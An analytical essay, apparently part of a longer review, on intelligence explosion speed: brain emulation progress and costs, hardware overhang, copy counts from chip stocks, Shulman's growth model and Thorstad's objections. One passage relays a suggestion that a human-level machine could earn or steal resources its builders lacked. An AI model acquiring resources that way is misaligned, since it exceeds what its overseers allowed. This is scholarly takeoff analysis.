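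Hanson argued on economic grounds that emulation would arrive gradually. In the 2008 blog debate he imagined that dozens of groups would try once the price of a project with a 1% chance of success fell below a billion dollars. Most would fail within a decade. The winner would have spent everything on making its emulation faithful enough to talk sensibly, and the emulation would cost more to run than any human's wages, so the winner would have nothing to sell yet. News of its success would draw enormous investment to its rivals. Hanson could not imagine many approaches to emulation, so he thought rivals could copy the method and would be little more than a year behind.

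The winner would next look for ways to simplify the model without driving it mad. Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of savings to come easily and the rest slowly, from many small improvements. Sales would begin when an emulation cost less than human workers in some profession, and the first team to build one might not be the first to sell one. Regulators and customers could take further months or years to accept emulations.

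The expensive stage might be short, however. If an emulation costs a hundred times a professional's wage and engineers quickly make it a thousand times cheaper, it will soon cost a tenth of that wage. A one-year lead could also matter more than it does in ordinary business. Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied that the leading project could scan a few loyal experts, buy up much of the world's computing hardware and put millions of copies to work on improving the emulation. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so loyal, and pointed out that even twins fight. Shulman's scenario also requires each copy to be cheap, and the first emulation Hanson described would be too expensive.

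Energy could also slow an intelligence explosion. In most runs of Sandberg's model, the first emulation uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's electricity supply. Sandberg left the cost of energy out of the model.

In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), Nick Bostrom doubted that the first product of this research would be a faithful copy. He thought cruder emulations would come earlier and produce a distorted, roughly human mind. Even before that, he expected the work to contribute to "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying its biology. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends this worry to any programme that solves between 5% and 95% of the problems, since AI developers could use much of the resulting knowledge. On this view, the knowledge gained from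 completing nine-tenths of an emulation is valuable even though the unfinished emulation is useless as a worker, so AI would improve for years before the first digital person existed.

So far, there is limited evidence for this spillover. The founding idea of artificial neural networks came from biology, but the 2026 memo judges that neuroscience now contributes little to progress in AI. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. That estimate assumes that neuroscience keeps contributing at roughly its past rate, so it could be far too low if researchers made one major discovery about how the brain learns.

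### Where the field stood in 2025 and 2026

The following table shows the position in early 2026, mainly from Schons's essay and the memo.

| Brain | Nerve cells | Wiring diagram | What the best models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete since 1986 | Crawl, but cannot learn |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete since 2024 | Reproduce parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | None for the whole brain | Cover small regions, such as 50,000 cells of visual cortex |
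| Human | 86 billion | None | Cover every cell, with guessed wiring |

The fly model came from a group at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers fed an artificial sugar signal into the model's taste cells and let the activity spread through the real wiring diagram. The resulting patterns roughly matched recordings from living flies. However, the researchers had to silence most of the simulated brain to stop it from interfering, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

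The human model, from Fudan University in 2024, is much less impressive than its size suggests. It ran on 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120th of natural speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. The team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each cell only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses a real one has. The model is therefore not a copy of anyone's brain, though it does show that a computer can now simulate 86 billion simple cells.

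The worm is the strongest evidence that computing power is not the main obstacle. A computer chip from the 1980s could have simulated about 2,000 simple nerve cells, more than six times as many as the worm has, and biologists have had a map of its wiring for forty years. They lack a record of what the cells do. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's cells for a few minutes, and only while researchers hold it still. When it crawls freely, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and the tracking software loses the cells. Schons argues that this makes the worm harder to emulate than some larger animals, so the failure to emulate it is a weaker argument against emulation than critics suppose.

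*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the whole field, describing current models as "severely data-constrained". No method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the cells in any animal's brain. Very few datasets combine a recording of living activity with a wiring diagram of the same individual. For the most ambitious one, researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 cells in a larval zebrafish while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. This took hundreds of attempts and cost more than $10 million.

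Hardware matters too, but mainly the memory and the connections between chips. When a simulation is spread over thousands of chips, most of them are idle most of the time, waiting for data from the others.

Wiring diagrams are getting cheaper fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research foundation, estimated that a map of the mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion, with people correcting the software's tracing errors by hand. Schons now thinks a mouse map might take five years and cost between $100 million and a few hundred million, largely because a new AI tool from Google cuts the hand correction about eightyfold. If the new estimate is right, the price has fallen at least twentyfold in about three years. This is some evidence that a single obstacle to brain simulation can be overcome quickly.

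Recording from living brains has not had a comparable breakthrough. The best optical methods follow about a million neurons, 20 times a second. Following all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second would take about 860,000 times as much data. Microscopes can also reach only a small part of a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings from mammals to remain incomplete for the foreseeable future. Researchers will therefore have to learn to predict what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

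Schons expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million cells, such as a fly's or a young fish's, in three to eight years, for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human emulation in the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Either the mouse or the human emulation could cost ten times as much, and the human one could come 20 to 50 years later than he estimates. His cost for the human emulation also assumes cheaper equipment, since he estimates that a first human wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion with current technology.

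These would be generic brains that combine data from many people, without any one person's memories. A generic brain might have to be taught before it could do skilled work. This weakens Hanson's picture of a sharp threshold, in which the first successful simulation knows everything an experienced worker knows.

### Missing data and expensive chips

With data this short, the situation resembles the runs of Sandberg's model in which neuroscience is the last piece to be ready. If the main open problem is how to infer a cell's behaviour from its structure, somebody might solve it next year or in forty years. The solution would probably help with simulating mouse and human brains at about the same time, which makes sudden success more likely.

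Running costs suggest the opposite. The 2026 memo estimates that one human emulation at natural speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, the standard AI chip of a few years ago, mostly because the state of every synapse has to fit in memory. These estimates are rough, and the author worked out some of them with the language model Claude. At $2 an hour per chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour, which is 200 times the rate of a professional who charges $200 an hour. Running the emulation faster would narrow the gap, but the memo puts the limit at about five times natural speed. All the AI chips that the memo expects to exist at the end of 2026 could together run about 2,000 emulated people.

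If an H100 costs about $30,000, then 20,000 of them cost $600 million. By Sandberg's measure, a million dollars therefore buys one six-hundredth of an emulation, which is within the range for runs in which computing power arrives last. If somebody solved the data problem tomorrow, the first emulation would be the expensive curiosity that Hanson described.

But nobody expects the data soon, and chips will probably keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years. By 2048, around Schons's date for the first human emulation, the chips for one emulation would cost about $300,000, so a million dollars would buy enough for three. If neuroscience then took another 20 years, a million dollars would buy enough for about 3,500. On these assumptions, a longer delay in neuroscience means a more sudden economic effect when emulation works. If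 chip prices level off early, as Sandberg's S-shaped curves allow, the first emulations could still be expensive however late they come.

Other kinds of AI may overtake brain emulation. The memo forecasts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, well before the first human emulation. Such AI could take over the software and the design of experiments, but laboratory-grown nerve cells would still need one to three months to mature, and technicians or robots would still have to slice and stain a brain. The memo estimates that even with superintelligent help and about $10 billion of equipment, a human emulation would take at least six months, and more likely over a year. Schons also doubts that AI could speed up every step of a process with dozens of interdependent stages. An emulation that arrived this way would be sudden by the standards of neuroscience, but it would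 probably have little effect on the speed of an intelligence explosion, because cheaper machines would already be driving it.

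## How much spare computing power exists when a method first works

The longer neuroscientists take to finish a brain emulation, the cheaper chips become, and the more copies can run as soon as one works. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) makes the same argument about machine intelligence in general.

### Hardware last or software last

They began with an older forecast by writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. In this forecast, computing power beyond that of a human brain becomes cheap within a few decades, and somebody writes human-level software within about 20 years after that, so human-level AI probably exists before 2060. Critics, including Chalmers, objected to the step from hardware to software, because nobody learns how to program a mind just by owning a fast computer.

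In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about the paper, Sandberg conceded a good deal to the critics. Faster hardware had improved chess programs, text processing and computer vision, but better software often brought bigger jumps. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved to match. He suspected serial bottlenecks, steps that cannot start until the previous one finishes. Researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so 10,000 of them working for a year probably cannot match 1,000 working for ten years.

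Anyone who finds this persuasive will expect an intelligence explosion late, if at all. Shulman and Sandberg argued that they should also expect a sharper one:

1. A machine's effective intelligence rises with the hardware available, because its owner can run it faster, make it more powerful or run more copies.
2. The more effective intelligence there is, the bigger and faster the explosion.
3. If hardware is the last thing needed, the first human-level system takes nearly all the computing power its builders can afford. They cannot run many more copies until they get more hardware, so the explosion at first grows only as fast as hardware does.
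4. If software is the last thing needed, hardware has kept improving beyond what one human-level system requires. This surplus is the hardware overhang, and the builders can immediately use it for many copies or very fast ones.
5. An early explosion should therefore start gradually, and a late one should be sharp.

If a human-level system needed 1,000 times the computing power that a large project could afford in 2030, and the affordable amount doubled every two years, the hardware would be ready in about 2050. If programmers finished the software in 2040, they would have to wait ten years to run one copy, and they could run two in 2052 and four in 2054. If they finished it in 2070, they could run about 1,000 copies on the first day.

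Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an intelligence explosion that is both late and smooth. "Late" means after the necessary hardware becomes available, regardless of the calendar date. If a method needs very little computing power, the hardware to run it may have existed for years.

The argument also applies to brain emulation, with neuroscience in place of software. Sandberg suggested speeding up brain scanning so that emulations would arrive while hardware was still scarce, but he warned that a delay in neuroscience would bring back the overhang of spare computing power. On this view, a method's effect on the speed of an intelligence explosion depends on which of its ingredients arrives last.

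A late and smooth explosion is still possible if computers stop improving, as they do in many runs of Sandberg's 2014 model. Serial bottlenecks are also a problem for the argument itself, because if ten times as many people cannot do research ten times as fast, the same should be true of ten times as many copies. Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), partly answers this by pointing out that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may be able to run the first AIs at far more than human speed. A machine that thinks 100 times as fast finishes a long chain of reasoning in a hundredth of the time, though it still has to wait for chemical reactions.

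### Counting the copies

A simple division gives the size of the overhang:

copies = available computing power / computing power per system

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the world's stock of AI chips in its *AI Chip Sales* database. It measures the stock in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. Most of the estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a stock of about 50 million at the end of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has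 about 1.5 million.

The table divides these two amounts by the needs of three kinds of system.

| System | H100-equivalents per copy | Copies on the world's stock | Copies in the largest data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain emulation at natural speed | 10,000–40,000 | 1,250–5,000 | 40–150 |
| Large language model | 0.014–0.56 | 90 million–3.6 billion | 3–100 million |
| Brain-like AGI, on Byrnes's guess | about 0.33 | 150 million | 4.5 million |

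The emulation figures come from the 2026 memo. The language model is Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates that 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips, about 40% of the world's computing power for AI at the end of 2025, could together run it at between 500 million and 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At 35 tokens per second for each copy, about the slowest speed that users find acceptable, this equals 14 million to 570 million copies. The table assumes that the world's other AI chips would perform as well.

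The range is wide because the computing power each copy needs depends on how much text it has to keep track of. The high figure is for requests of 8,000 tokens, and the low one is for requests of 128,000, which are more typical of long programming jobs.

Kimi is also cheaper to run than the best closed models. OpenAI charged 7.5 times Kimi's price per token for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Moonshot charges little more than its costs, so GPT-5.5 probably cost about four times as much to run as Kimi. Even if the newest models cost ten times as much as Kimi, the world's chips could run at least nine million copies of them.

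The last row is based on a guess by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. He thinks one consumer graphics card could run what he calls brain-like AGI, a general AI that uses the brain's learning method without copying any particular brain. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a third of an H100's peak speed. Epoch AI counts only dedicated AI chips, so the gaming cards in people's homes would add to the 150 million.

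The table shows how many human-level systems could run if each needed this much computing power. These figures are not yet numbers of workers. Kimi writes about ten times as fast as a person speaks, but it cannot do many things that a person can.

The rows differ by more than computing power would grow during most delays. On Byrnes's guess, the same chips could run at least 30,000 times as many brain-like AGIs as emulations. If computing power doubles every two years, it takes 30 years to grow by that factor. The technique therefore affects the overhang by determining how much computing power each copy needs, as well as which ingredient comes last. Shulman and Sandberg give little emphasis to the first effect.

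### Why training leaves room for copies

To train a language model, a program feeds it text, compares its prediction of each token with the actual token, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. When the finished model runs, its parameters stay fixed. It reads a request and writes its answer one token at a time.

Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter in use, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the program also works backwards through the network to find how much each parameter contributed to the error.

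Say a company trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days. In the next 100 days, the same chips could process three times as many tokens, or 90 trillion. That is about 10 million per second, enough for 300,000 copies at 35 tokens per second. This figure doesn't depend on the model's size, because a model ten times as large needs ten times as many chips to finish training in 100 days, and those chips can also run 300,000 copies.

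The real number is lower because the copies also have to read. With eight tokens read for each one written, as in Epoch AI's shortest requests, it falls to about 33,000. Writing also uses the chips less efficiently than training does, because they have to fetch the model's parameters from memory to write each token. For Kimi, that means moving 500 gigabytes, but one fetch can serve many copies at once. On a rack of 72 chips, adding copies slows each one but raises the total output until there are about 870 copies, when the chips are calculating as fast as they can.

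Copies of a language model can share one set of parameters because the parameters do not change when the model runs. A brain emulation learns by changing its synapses, so two copies with different experiences soon differ, and each needs its own computer memory.

Training therefore weakens one step in Shulman and Sandberg's argument. They assumed that if hardware was the last thing needed, the first human-level system would leave little computing power for further copies. But training a language model takes all the computing power a company can afford. Once training ends, the same chips can run tens of thousands of copies, although the company must choose between running them and training a better model. An emulation project would not have this spare computing power, because its preparation is mostly scanning and experiments.

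Growth that follows hardware is also faster now than Sandberg had in mind in 2010, when he compared it to Moore's law. Doubling every two years multiplies computing power by about six in five years, while the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year would multiply it by more than 100. Epoch AI doubts that such growth can last without transforming the economy, since spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output.

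### Would the spare power already be in use?

Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* that a human-level machine that could read very fast would quickly learn a great deal from the internet. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), an online discussion of the book, a commenter asked why the machine would not have read most of the internet already, when it was less capable and still learning to read. Similarly, if extra chips are cheap and useful, and can partly make up for poor software, the builders should have bought them long before their machine reached human level. The commenter was probably Grace, who mentions in *Superintelligence 5*, another post in the series, that some of her thoughts are in the comments.

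If this is right, the overhang would be large only for a machine that first appeared at human level. Another participant replied that a method might be unable to use the extra resources until it worked, just as a machine that cannot read gains nothing from a library. The same participant recognized that this reply requires a separate explanation of why the method suddenly starts to work, because the spare resources would not explain it. The participant also suggested that a human-level machine could earn or steal resources that its builders lacked, which would matter more to a few people in a basement than to a well-funded government project.

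The history of language models supports the objection about reading. The models acquired their abilities by training on much of the public internet, so by the time they could do professional work, they had already used the resource that Bostrom expected to speed up their learning.

The evidence on hardware is more mixed. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) quotes New York Times figures that OpenAI used 18 quintillion calculations to train GPT-1 in 2018 and nearly an octillion, about 50 million times as many, to train GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A single H100 could repeat GPT-1's training in less than a day. The world therefore had far more computing power in 2018 than anyone was using to train language models, so the overhang for this method was huge.

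Developers used up much of this overhang over eight years, while their models were still well short of human level. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the increase in computing power. If chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same money would have bought about eight times as much computing power in 2026 as in 2018. Most of the rest came from larger budgets, which companies could justify because each larger model was more useful than the last.

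But the reply is partly right. For decades, AI researchers could do little with most of the world's computing power. A computer a thousand times faster would not have given Cyc any common sense, because Cyc needed more rules. Once researchers had neural networks that improved reliably with more computation, they began to use far more of it. Language models could barely write a coherent page at that point, so eight years of steady improvement followed.

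A leading laboratory now has much less room to expand suddenly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Even if it had rented all the others, it would have had only seven to ten times as much computing power. The other chips were also in use. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to supply them grows 3.4-fold, and the price of renting chips rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. A company with the first human-level system would have to outbid the chips' current users, though it could probably afford to.

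An overhang can also form after a system first works. A participant in the reading group argued that programmers get a program to run before they make it fast. He guessed that they could make a new AI 1,000 times more efficient and buy 1,000 times as much hardware for it, a millionfold gain within about two years. Grace's objection applies here too, since the builders would have had good reasons to do much of this earlier.

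The record of language models supports his claim about efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, the cost would fall a thousandfold in just over three years. The savings come partly from new, smaller models that match the old ones, so they can arrive before anyone perfects the original program. His thousandfold increase in hardware is much less plausible for a laboratory that already has a tenth of the world's chips.

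The objection is weaker against a new method that can use chips bought for an older one. Brain emulation is the clearest example of a method that cannot use more hardware until it works, but its running costs would keep the number of copies small. A system that ran on one graphics card would not have this limit. If it did nothing useful until it was almost finished, nobody would have had a reason to buy much hardware for it, but the data centres built for language models could run millions of copies.

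## How each kind of machine could improve its successors

Millions of copies of an AI running on spare chips would speed up AI research only if they were good at it. Their most valuable work would be making the next version cheaper to run or more intelligent, and how hard that is depends partly on how people built the current version.

### Shulman's growth model

Carl Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, argued that emulations could themselves make the many small improvements that Hanson expected to bring down the cost of emulations. Once a project can run an emulation of one of its own engineers for less than an engineer's salary, it no longer needs to hire people. It can run the emulation at high speed while the emulation studies an unfamiliar field, then copy it many times, so that only hardware limits the size of the research staff.

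Shulman's model has three quantities:

- s is the stock of knowledge, measured as the researcher-years that people and emulations have spent on improving the design.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has, which stays fixed in the short run.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

The workforce is h times e, and each researcher adds one researcher-year to the stock every year:

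growth of s per year = h × e(s)

The expression e(s) means that e depends on s, because a project that knows more can run more researchers on the same hardware.

For example, 1,000 people who work for ten years add 10,000 researcher-years. If the project can then run a million emulated researchers, they add the next 10,000 in just under four days. This assumes that output grows in proportion to the workforce. In practice, some researchers would duplicate each other's work and others would wait for results. If output grows only with the square root of the workforce, the million do about 32 times as much as the thousand, and the same work takes nearly four months.

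Shulman did not say how e depends on s. A simple choice is to make e proportional to s to the power k. Doubling the stock of knowledge then doubles the number of researchers if k is 1 and quadruples it if k is 2. If k is ½, the project needs four times the knowledge to get twice the researchers. The relative growth rate of s, its growth divided by s, is proportional to h × s^(k−1). This rate falls as s rises if k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1.

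The table shows a project whose first emulated researchers would double the stock of knowledge in a year if their number never changed.

| k | First doubling of knowledge | Second | Third | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 9.9 months | 14.1 months | 19.9 months | Relative growth slows |
| 1 | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | 8.3 months | Growth is exponential |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | Growth runs away |

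In the last row, infinitely many doublings fit into twelve months. No real project can complete that many, so k would have to fall before the twelve months end.

Shulman wrote that a project growing at a steady rate would get "an immediate explosion" from ten times as much hardware. With the choice of e(s) used here, ten times the hardware divides every time in the table by ten, but growth still slows if k is ½. An outsider might not notice the slowing for a while, because a large hardware overhang can make takeoff fast even when each doubling takes longer than the last. With a hundred times the hardware and k at ½, for example, the stock of knowledge grows a thousandfold in about seven and a half months.

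### How k relates to r

Researchers studying AI usually measure the strength of this feedback with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains r with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AIs.

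If the second doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the third takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress is slowing, and r is about 0.6. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, later doublings come faster still, and r is about 1.7. Both cases have diminishing returns, since each doubling takes more papers than the last. Progress accelerates if the number of papers needed grows less than twofold each time, that is, if r is above 1.

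Shulman's k and r are the same number under these assumptions:

1. The amount of hardware stays fixed.
2. Twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work. If output rises only with the square root of the workforce, r is half of k, and k has to exceed 2 for growth to run away.
3. Better researchers count as more researchers, so a change that makes each one twice as productive counts the same as a change that halves its running cost.
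4. Research needs nothing except researchers. In particular, extra researchers do not need extra computing power for experiments.
5. The value stays the same as the software improves.

The fourth assumption is doubtful for today's AI. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model that counts only research labour will overstate the case for an explosion if experiments matter and software progress does not make them much cheaper. The fifth is certainly false in the long run, because physics limits how efficient software can get.

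Estimates of r for current AI range from below 1 to above 1, but progress can be fast either way. Forethought supposes that software takes a month to double when AI first fully automates the research. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, and the formula gives infinite progress in under three months.

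### What each kind of machine can change

A symbolic system is made of rules and code that a sufficiently skilled machine could read and edit. Speed is the easiest thing to improve, because the machine can check that the new code gives the same answers as the old. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that a program for optimising code could work on its own source without knowing anything about the outside world. Code that runs ten times as fast raises Shulman's e tenfold. But the participant also noted that every task has a best possible algorithm, so these gains eventually run out.

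Making the system more intelligent is harder, because the new version has to give different answers and the machine has to judge whether they are better. Foresight Institute's essay makes the related point that most real improvements to software change what the program does, and that the hardest part of programming is designing the program at the level of concepts. Eurisko could edit its own code, but it could not make this kind of judgement. A human-level symbolic system presumably could, and it would have the advantage of seeing the reason for each of its mistakes.

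The owners of brain emulations can choose whom to scan, then copy the emulations and speed them up. They can also give many copies different training and keep the best. But an engineer who wanted to make an emulated physicist better at physics would not know which of its trillions of synapses to change.

Speed alone could make an emulation powerful. In the comments collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Shulman imagined an emulation that spent a hundred years studying in eight hours and then split into a million copies. It would have to run about 110,000 times as fast as a person. At five times natural speed, the limit in the 2026 memo on emulation, the same study would take twenty years.

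Copies also have to work well together. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* describes competitive pressures that would favour groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. If copies agreed to be switched off when better ones appeared, their owner could select the best ones much more easily.

The code that trains a neural network is as readable as any other program, but the network it produces is a mass of numbers. A language model building a better successor would mostly change the training code and data. It usually could not tell from reading them whether a change would help, so it would train small networks with and without the change, compare them, and repeat the test at a larger size. Each test uses chips that could otherwise run more copies of the language model.

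Suppose 1,000 human researchers propose 1,000 changes a week, and the laboratory has just enough chips to test them all. If a million copies of a language model replace the people, they might propose a million changes, but the chips can still test only 1,000. To make faster progress than the people did, the copies would have to choose better experiments or design experiments that need less computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether such a shortage would stop an explosion driven by software alone. If extra thinking cannot make up for a lack of experiments, research speed has a limit no matter how many copies there are.

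Training time is another obstacle. If every generation takes three months to train, there can be only four generations a year, whatever the researchers discover. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI researchers could keep shortening them. This is plausible, but a method that halves the computation needed for training lets developers train either the same model in half the time or a larger model in the same time. If they want both better models and shorter runs, they have to divide the gains between the two.

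### The dispute over cheaper emulations

Hanson expected easy early gains of several orders of magnitude in the efficiency of emulations. Yudkowsky doubted that engineers could achieve them without understanding the software. He compared the problem to simulating a bird. The claim that someone could make the simulation a thousand times more efficient without knowing how the bird works is much stronger than the claim that they could copy the whole bird. He argued that anyone who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane could also make it more intelligent.

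Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably contain far more detail than it needed. If so, engineers with a good test could remove some of the excess by trial and error, without a theory of thought. They might remove one chemical from the model, test whether the emulation still reasoned normally, and leave the chemical out if it did. Yudkowsky also objected to such tests on ethical grounds, because the failures would produce damaged minds. Hanson thought the tests would be acceptable with willing volunteers.

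Both can be right about different savings. Trial and error can remove detail that has no effect on thought, and Hanson's estimate depends on how much of that detail there is. After that, engineers can replace the remaining parts with something simpler only if they know what those parts compute. Byrnes's guess that a brain-like AGI could run on one graphics card assumes that somebody has that knowledge. A project at this stage would be designing minds rather than merely copying people.

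### Getting beyond human level

If emulations become a thousand times cheaper, a project can run a thousand times as many, but each one is still only as intelligent as the person it copies. Chalmers argued that machines will get beyond human level only through an "extendible" method, one that people or machines can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

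Emulation may have the same limitation. Making a copy of a brain more accurate brings it closer to the original person but, beyond a certain point, doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers thought the other methods would probably be extendible. Programmers can improve nearly any program, and researchers can improve a learning algorithm or give it more training.

Chalmers did not count extra speed as extra intelligence. This may be too strict for someone interested in the pace of research, because a million fast engineers could transform an industry even if none of them were a genius. Shulman's model measures this kind of growth. But the limitation matters for takeoff as defined here, which ends with machines far above human level. Chalmers thought emulation could still help to reach them. Researchers might learn from a working emulation how to modify brains, or fast emulations might find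 an extendible method sooner than people would. Shulman likewise suggested that millions of emulations could write a superhuman AI by hand, in which case a takeoff that began with brain emulation would end with symbolic AI.

Bostrom's view that recalcitrance would fall after the first human emulation fits this pattern. He thought engineers could also try new ways of organising groups of emulations. But he expected recalcitrance to rise again as they used up the easy improvements, and thought restrictive regulation might raise it further.

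In Shulman's model, suppose k is 2 until engineers have made emulations a thousand times more efficient, and ½ afterwards. The project starts, as before, with a workforce that would double its knowledge in a year if it never grew. Efficiency then doubles ten times in under a year. The first doubling takes three and a half months and the tenth takes five days. But the eleventh takes 23 days, the twelfth 46 and the thirteenth 91. Anyone who extrapolated the trend right after the tenth doubling would have expected infinitely many more within two weeks.

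### Could one project run away with the lead?

Shulman suggested that a leader could pull ahead by having its emulations design cheaper ones. Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". He argued that a successful product brings wealth, but anyone else with wealth can also invest in research. Yudkowsky replied that the leader would get its researchers at cost while others paid the market price, and that this advantage would grow over time.

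Hanson answered that the true cost of using something yourself is the income you give up by not selling or renting it. Suppose an emulated researcher costs $20 an hour to run and rents for $100 an hour. A leader that uses one for its own research gives up $100 of rent an hour, and a rival pays $100 to rent one, so an hour of research costs both firms the same, even though the leader is richer. Hanson added that if firms gained much by buying from themselves, they would merge into huge conglomerates, but real conglomerates are usually less efficient than smaller firms.

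This argument works if the leader rents out its emulations. If it keeps them all, a rival might have to hire people at $200 an hour. Shulman thought a leader would have good reason to keep them, because selling the technology could reveal its secrets and competition would then drive down the price. The economist James Miller supported Hanson, arguing that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money it needed. Shulman replied that such loans require secure contracts and a government that does not seize the technology.

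Foresight Institute's essay makes a similar economic argument about a single AI working alone. One machine equal to one of the essay's 30,000 researchers would add almost nothing to the field's progress. It would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. Everyone else's machines would improve along with it, which would keep delaying the point at which it could profitably do all its own research.

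The chips used to train a language model can run roughly 33,000 copies of it. If each copy were as good as a human researcher, one company would have a workforce larger than the whole field the essay describes. This would change the comparison, because the company would no longer depend on outsiders for research labour, though it might still buy its chips and sell its services.

Hanson's objection is mainly about who controls an intelligence explosion. If the leader rents emulations to everyone, more firms do the research, and the total effort can rise just as quickly.

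### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect accelerating growth to last until machines are far beyond human level. He considers the claim that it will extraordinary, so he thinks it needs strong evidence. His cautionary example is world population, whose growth accelerated for much of the twentieth century. A 1960 model predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026, but the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion.

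Thorstad thinks Chalmers and Bostrom do not meet this standard. Chalmers supported the idea that more intelligent designers create proportionately more intelligent systems by pointing out that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person did not. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation, from a time when computer scientists had hardly begun to use up the easy discoveries. He also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but could not have designed a computer. Thorstad accepts Bostrom's claim that the first emulations would improve quickly, but he sees no reason to think the improvements would last long enough to produce superintelligence. The example with ten fast doublings shows how they might end too soon.

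Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas become harder to find. Each billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold. Thorstad says replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this problem, because the remaining ideas are themselves harder to find.

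But r already accounts for this difficulty, and Thorstad's own example of Moore's law implies a high value. An eighteenfold increase in effort is a little over four doublings. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled more than 21 times in the same period. Assuming that cumulative effort grew as fast as yearly effort, capacity doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, so r was about 5 even though ideas became much harder to find. There was no explosion because the chips did not do the research, and because engineers had to build new factories for each generation of chips.

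Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings and weather forecasts. Whether gains are linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Each 400 points on the standard chess scale multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers had already noted that an argument for explosive growth can work on one scale of intelligence and fail on another. Shulman partly avoids the problem by counting researchers in his model, but someone still has to decide how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth.

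Bottlenecks and physical limits are harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays the same, the whole process is only ten times as fast. Forethought accepts that physical limits will eventually stop any explosion but thinks they could be far above the abilities of the first fully automated AI researchers. Nobody knows how far above they are. The evidence on r is also poor. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the data weak and the usual models badly specified.

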